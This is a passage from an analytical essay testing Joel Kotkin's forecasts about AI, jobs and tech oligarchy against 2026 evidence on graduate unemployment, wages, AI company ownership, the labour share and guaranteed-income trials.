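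Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the summer of 2026, reasoning that its graduates were the first to enter the job market after AI had become common at work. They found no significant rise in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The official unemployment rate leaves out graduates who want a job but are not actively looking for one. Including them made the rate almost two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. The household survey they used reaches relatively few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest effect.

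These results are compatible with Stanford's. A graduate who fails to become a programmer may take a job in a shop, stay in an old job or return to university, none of which raises unemployment. According to the New York Fed, 42.5 per cent of recent graduates work in jobs that do not usually require a degree. This is the sort of downward movement Kotkin describes, but the problem is old, and the rate was higher in the early 2010s.

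Researchers at the New York Fed attribute 64 per cent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, the Daily Upside reports. They say managers find it harder to train beginners who are not in the office. The rise was small, from 3.1 per cent in 2017–2019 to 3.7 per cent in 2022–2025, and most of that period came before AI could do much office work. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* blames low hiring across the whole economy and points out that the information industry, which many consider especially exposed to AI, employs only 2.3 per cent of young graduates. The industry's small share is weaker evidence than it looks, because banks, hospitals and insurers also employ programmers and analysts.

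Kotkin also predicts that graduates' pay will fall. The college wage premium, the extra pay that goes with a degree, is a rough test of this. In 2024 the median full-time worker with a bachelor's degree earned about 66 per cent more than one with only a high-school diploma, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The premium was 67 per cent in 2019, so it had barely changed two years after ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that through June 2026 the adjustment had appeared more in employment than in base pay. Employers rarely cut the salaries of existing staff, so pay may take longer to respond.

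### What economists expect

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, attributes most of the disagreement among forecasters to differing views on how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably and how many new jobs will appear as it does. Kotkin's darkest prediction would come true only if AI improves quickly and new jobs are scarce. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects something close to that and has said AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

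Tawil places Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics, among those who expect AI to spread over decades, and quotes a 2024 article in which Acemoglu argued that neither theory nor data supported forecasts of extraordinary productivity gains. If he is right, mass redundancy is also unlikely, since it would raise productivity sharply. EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026) summarises an interview with Jed Kolko, a former senior official at the US Commerce Department. According to the summary, AI's effects are visible in share prices, investment and electricity demand but hardly at all in labour markets, "at least not yet".

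Tyler Cowen of George Mason University agrees with Kotkin about who will lose but not about how many. In a talk covered in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said that lawyers, consultants and finance partners were most at risk, and that physical presence and personal skills would become more valuable. But he expects no mass unemployment, and thinks life for most Americans may feel more normal than before. In Kotkin's terms, much of the clerisy would lose out, but no new class of serfs would form.

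Goldman's forecast is more worrying than its layoff count. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, the bank expects most of the layoffs to come in a recession, because companies have usually made automation cuts during downturns. One in 11 workers would be about 15 million people. Those with the most to lose may be older than the workers in the Stanford study. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers aged 35 and over are suffering the most and take about five weeks longer to find a new job.

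### Are the trades safe?

Skilled trades pay reasonably well, but less than many of the jobs Kotkin expects to disappear. In May 2024 the median plumber earned about $63,000 a year and the median electrician about $62,000, compared with $49,500 across all occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The median accountant earned about $82,000 and the median software developer about $133,000. A young person who chose plumbing over a shop job would earn much more. An accountant who retrained as a plumber would stay in the middle class but, at those medians, would take a pay cut of nearly a quarter.

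For now AI is creating work for these trades. Goldman estimates that data-centre construction employment has grown by 319,000 relative to trend since 2022, up from an estimate of 212,000 in June 2026. In November, when total employment fell, specialist contractors on non-residential buildings added 8,800 jobs. Kotkin can fairly cite this as support, but much of the work ends when the buildings are finished, and it depends on technology companies run by the tech oligarchs he warns about continuing to spend more than $1 trillion a year.

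Robots are the longer-term threat. Kotkin's source thought they were unlikely to match skilled manual workers before about 2033. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. That trial involved a repetitive task in an orderly factory, which is much easier than finding and fixing a leak in someone's home. The same month the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, which is remarkable for a model not built for robots but too unreliable for home repairs. Repair work in people's homes looks safer than production work in factories, so the manufacturing jobs Kotkin welcomes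 may be the first of the manual jobs he favours to disappear.

### Why the data may not settle the forecast

Most of this evidence describes employers who were using much weaker AI than they can buy now. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In April 2026, Tawil cited a best score of 4.17 per cent as a reason to expect slow change. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent. Nearly all of that improvement came after Anthropic's March study of unemployment, and Stanford's payroll data end in June.

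A higher score does not translate directly into lost jobs. In March, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 equalled or beat professionals on 83 per cent of tasks in a different test of well-defined assignments, yet unemployment among exposed workers had barely moved. A client who gets acceptable work two times in five must check all of it and find someone to redo the rest. Adoption also takes time, and Goldman estimates that only 25 per cent of American workplaces use AI. By mid-2026, the hiring gap had not spread to workers in their thirties and forties, and the pay of experienced office staff had not begun to fall. If Kotkin is right, both should happen over the next few years.

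## Why does Kotkin expect AI to make people dependent on tech owners and basic income?

Kotkin expects AI to lead to basic income through a series of steps, most of which he and Toplansky describe in their 2025 chapter. He argues that advanced AI needs so much capital, data and computing power that it favours the largest technology companies. New AI firms come to depend on those companies, so the profits go to much the same owners. AI then eliminates many middle- and working-class jobs, and the state has to expand welfare to prevent social breakdown, leaving most people dependent on the generosity of a small digital elite.

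Job losses so far have been nowhere near that scale. The claims about ownership, however, do not depend on forecasts, and company filings from late 2026 are a good test of them.

### Who owns the AI companies?

Kotkin and Toplansky expect the new AI firms to become "satrapies" of the existing tech giants. A satrapy was a province of the Persian empire, governed on the king's behalf. They cite the $13 billion Microsoft had put into OpenAI "for roughly half ownership" and the $7 billion Google and Amazon had committed to Anthropic. They add that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already dominate cloud computing, which AI firms need.

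They were right about the cost. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI has committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Data seems to have been less of an obstacle, since both firms built leading models without a search engine or social network of their own.

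The ownership claim is much weaker. Microsoft's "half" was a right to profits rather than votes, and it no longer exists. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the company, according to 金融界 (2026), a Chinese financial news site, and later funding rounds have probably diluted that stake. A nonprofit controls OpenAI's commercial business and held an interest in it worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

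Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Amazon owned 14.6 per cent and Google 13.4 per cent, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), but none of those shares carries a vote. Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a special share, so Amazon and Google cannot use their shares to dismiss its chief executive the way a Persian king could dismiss a satrap.

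Kotkin's case is stronger if dependence means being bound by contracts rather than owned through shares. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. About 44 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11 per cent in 2023, and those companies keep a fee. Anthropic warns investors that these partners can see its prices and may put their own needs first. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

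The dependence is partly mutual, though. Prior (2026) reports in Foreign Policy Journal that Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI in its last financial year, so Microsoft would suffer if OpenAI failed. Anthropic also has several suppliers to choose from, and by Mowshowitz's count it had $131 billion on hand before the listing raised another $81 billion.

Kotkin has since softened his position. In spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (October 2026), he wrote that some big AI companies may join the elite, while many are "largely owned by the existing tech oligarchies". That phrase does not fit OpenAI or Anthropic. As support, he cited an analyst who had "recently" said in MIT Technology Review that there is no AI without Big Tech, but the linked article dates from December 2023, before most of these deals.

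The concession does little to weaken his larger argument, which depends on there being a small group of owners. Whether that group includes Anthropic's founders makes no difference to a displaced accountant. In April, Jennifer Harris estimated in a New York Times essay, quoted in New Savanna's *How long can democracy withstand the assault of AI?* (2026), that at most about 3 per cent of households owned a share of the AI companies. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy Anthropic's stock, and many Americans already hold Amazon and Google through their pensions. But the richest tenth of households own the great majority of American shares, so a public listing spreads the gains less widely than it might seem.

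### Do the gains go to owners?

The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, is at a record low in the United States. In businesses outside farming, it was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). In early 2000 it was 63.9 per cent (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). A broader measure, covering the whole economy, fell to 49.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. If it stays there, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

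AI cannot have caused most of the fall in labor's share of US national income. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the fall to 2001, in a speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the growing dominance of large firms, among other things. AI may have contributed to the latest drop, of 0.9 points in a single quarter, but the figures alone are not enough to establish that.

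These statistics also leave out much of what owners have gained from AI, because national income excludes rising share prices. Amazon and Google had a paper gain of roughly $260 billion on Anthropic at its listing, and none of it lowers the labour share. The omission matters to Kotkin's argument because he cares more about property than income.

The economist Paul Krugman agrees with Kotkin about who gains from AI but disagrees about how workers lose. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that spending on AI is crowding out investment in housing, factories and much else. A data centre employs far fewer people than a factory that cost the same to build, so shifting investment from factories to data centres reduces the demand for labour even if AI replaces no workers. Krugman expects slower wage growth, and conceivably falling real wages, but probably not mass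 unemployment. He also thinks a falling labour share of income will strengthen oligarchy, because a few very rich people own so much of the capital.

If Krugman is right, Kotkin's claim about oligarchs can still hold, but his argument no longer leads to basic income. People whose wages stagnate still earn most of their living. They might want higher pay, cheaper housing or heavier taxes on wealth, but they would not need the state to replace their wages.

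### What the founders told Ferenstein

Kotkin relies heavily on the journalist Gregory Ferenstein to show that tech leaders want a dependent public. *The Anti-AI Backlash is Building Against Tech Oligarchs Playing God* (Kotkin, 2026) reports that Ferenstein "interviewed 147 internet company founders", who expected a small group of talented people to generate more and more of the wealth while the rest lived on gig work and government aid. Kotkin adds that AI has made this future "ever more probable".

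Ferenstein describes his survey differently in City Journal's *The Disrupters*. He emailed a questionnaire to thousands of founders listed in a start-up database, and his final sample included 147 of them. He separately interviewed only a handful of billionaires and other well-known figures. Much of the polling is more than ten years old, since he already had answers from 129 founders when he spoke at Brookings (2016). Most people who start a company never become rich, so a random sample of founders is weak evidence of the views of the few whom Kotkin calls oligarchs.

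Kotkin also omits Ferenstein's important qualification that this was the most common answer about what would happen "over the (very) long run". Ferenstein asked only 12 to 14 founders about inequality. They thought everyone could try to be an entrepreneur and that the few who succeeded would make the rest comfortable, so they were not describing a population with nothing to do. Their view contradicts Kotkin's statement, in New Geography's *Gavin Newsom's American Dystopia*, that Ferenstein found little interest in expanding entrepreneurship.

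A better survey supports part of Kotkin's case. In February 2017 Ferenstein and the political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra surveyed founders again, this time more than 600. Malhotra (2023) reports in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* that the founders favoured taxation and redistribution but were as hostile as Republican donors to regulation, especially labour-market regulation that would give workers more power over employers. By 2023 Malhotra suspected that the industry was moving right on other issues, so its support for redistribution may also have weakened.

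### Oligarchical socialism

Kotkin calls that combination oligarchical socialism, in which tech wealth funds payments to a population with little property or steady work. In *The Never-Ending Threat of Utopia*, a review of Kotkin's book, Price (2020) explains that the owners would benefit because they could avoid paying higher wages or investing in businesses that let other people rise. The recipients would have enough to live on but would never become better off.

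A few owners probably couldn't pay for a basic income today. Giving $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost roughly $265 billion a month, so Amazon's and Google's entire gain on Anthropic would cover about four weeks. For now, most of the money would have to come from ordinary taxpayers. Kotkin imagines oligarchs paying everyone's rent, but they could do so only if AI had already moved far more income to them.

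Kotkin and Toplansky compare people receiving basic income to Roman citizens who were displaced by slave labour and turned into servile consumers by "bread and circuses". The history supports this comparison less than it seems to. Gaius Gracchus, a reformer who also wanted to give land to the poor, introduced subsidized grain in 123 BC, and its recipients went on voting for decades. The satirist Juvenal, who coined the phrase, wrote that Romans stopped caring about public affairs once they no longer had votes to sell. By his account, they lost political power before they settled for bread. The emperors did use grain to keep the peace, so Kotkin could still argue that handouts help keep people powerless, even if they first lost power for other reasons.

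In his American version, which dates from October 2025, President Gavin Newsom meets the "Ten", a group of giant tech and finance firms, in Carmel, California. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is leading the race for president on a promise to redistribute wealth and property. To head off a revolt, Newsom and the firms agree to impose a universal basic income, and the owners give up some income but keep their assets. Governments have made similar bargains before. Bismarck introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s partly to draw workers away from socialism, though German workers went on to vote for the Social Democrats in growing numbers.

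Kotkin assumes the owners would all want the same bargain. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) uses an economic model to show why they might not. In the model, AI replaces all skilled workers, so everyone earns the same low wage. People buy goods in order of need, and a firm can sell only what they can afford. A few "oligarchs" own the firms and decide policy.

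Suppose that every good sells for $10 and costs $5 to make, and that workers earn $100 each and buy the ten goods they need most. If the government takes a third of profits and shares the money equally, each worker gets another $20 and buys twelve goods. The maker of the twelfth good gains customers and is better off despite the tax, while the maker of the fifth already had customers and loses a third of its profit. Makers of luxuries therefore want a basic income, or even limits on AI to preserve a middle class, while makers of necessities want neither. When the owners compete to lobby the government, the makers of necessities can win and keep payments at zero. On these assumptions, Kotkin's new serfs might have more to fear from getting no basic income than from depending on one.

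### Graduates on welfare

Kotkin expects the pressure for a guaranteed income to come from the educated as well as the poor. In *AI Could Turn Democrats Into the New Welfare Class* (Kotkin, 2025), he argues that AI threatens the professionals the Democratic Party has come to rely on, and that the party might respond with a guaranteed income for unemployed coders, screenwriters, paralegals and accountants. He warns that this would entrench "a new kind of dependency", caused by the loss of economic purpose rather than by poverty.

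Wonkette's *Unhinged Ghouls At 'Unherd' Salivate Over Idea Of Democrats Losing Jobs* replies that Kotkin seems untroubled by the job losses and worries only that someone might help the people affected. It also points out that corporate executives, not left-wing professionals, sent manufacturing jobs abroad. Much of this is about Kotkin's motives, and he could be right about what graduates will demand even if he enjoys the prospect. But the complaint exposes a gap in his argument, because an income from the state does not make graduates dependent if AI has already destroyed the work they trained for. Without the payment, they would depend on relatives, charity or whatever job they could get.

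There is little sign of such a movement so far, which is unsurprising while unemployment is only about 5 per cent among recent graduates and lower among graduates as a whole.

### Could a basic income make people independent?

Supporters of basic income make an argument close to Kotkin's own case for property. A small farmer could refuse a landlord's terms because he had something to live on, and a regular income could likewise let a worker refuse a bad employer. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Thomas Paine proposed taxing inheritances to pay everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. He called this a right, not charity, because private ownership of land had deprived people of a share in what was once common. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told Ferenstein that there were probably novelists driving for Uber who would contribute more if they could afford to write.

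Altman later helped fund the largest American trial of basic income, run by the nonprofit OpenResearch. From late 2020, 1,000 people with low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. Another 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so the money probably caused any later differences between them.

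*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), by Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, found that recipients were about two percentage points less likely to be employed and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. They received $12,000 a year in payments, while their income from other sources fell by about $1,500 a year. Recipients as a group were far from giving up work. But the quality of their jobs did not improve, and the largest increase in their use of time was in leisure, so the results did not bear out Altman's hopes either.

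Recipients spent about $310 more a month, mostly on food, housing and transport. Later papers from the trial reported that early improvements in stress and access to food had faded by the second year. They also reported that recipients saved a little more but borrowed more too, which left their net worth almost unchanged. The net worth result may be the most useful one for Kotkin, since three years of cash did not turn people without property into owners. A permanent payment might do more, because a bank is more likely to lend against an income that will continue.

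The trial could not test Kotkin's main fear, that tech owners would gain power over the people their taxes support. Donors supplied the money, so nobody had to tax the owners, and the owners gained no such power. Everyone knew the payments would stop after three years, and most local employers would not have noticed them. In Kotkin's scenario, most of the country receives payments, and the owners who fund them could threaten to move abroad or stop investing if the state asked for more.

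Alaska is a better guide to this question, because it has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. The state owns the fund, so residents rely on politicians rather than on an oil company's goodwill. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to save money.

Some tech leaders now propose shared ownership, either instead of cash or alongside it. Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* suggested taxing large companies in their own shares and giving every adult citizen a stake. He later floated giving everyone a portion of AI computing power to use or sell. Elon Musk has talked since 2023 of a "universal high income", but has given little detail about who would pay for it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policy memos that include proposals for public wealth funds, according to Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*.

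These plans weaken Kotkin's claim that the oligarchs offer only subsistence, since a share in a company is property. But they may not spread power. If a public fund held the kind of nonvoting stock that Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic, citizens would profit from the company but have no vote in how it was run.

### Kotkin's alternatives

Kotkin and Toplansky want society to "honour work first and foremost" rather than follow Rome. They suggest more practical training, lower taxes on people with modest incomes and help with day care for working parents. They also cite the technologist Jaron Lanier's idea that people should own their personal data and be able to sell it.

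The first three suggestions assume that jobs exist. Training a plumber helps if someone needs plumbing, and a tax cut is worth nothing to a person with no earnings. These policies suit Krugman's forecast, in which people keep working but their pay grows slowly, much better than Kotkin's warning that a large part of the population will become redundant.

Data ownership would give people some income besides wages, but probably not much. Facebook took in roughly $230 per user in the United States and Canada in 2023. Even if it had paid out all of that revenue, each user would have received about what a typical full-time worker earns in a day. Writers or doctors with specialized knowledge might get more by bargaining as a group.

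Kotkin bases self-government on property but, oddly, offers few ways to acquire it. Kotkin and Toplansky recall that governments in the last century acted against excessive concentration, but they do not propose new antitrust measures, public shareholdings or employee ownership. Girishankar's "AI Homestead" plan, in *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* (2026), comes closer to what Kotkin's theory requires. It covers skills and data, which also interest Kotkin, but adds support for starting businesses and community access to computing power. Its name recalls the Homestead Act of 1862, under which the federal government gave public land to settlers who farmed it, creating many of the small owners Kotkin admires.
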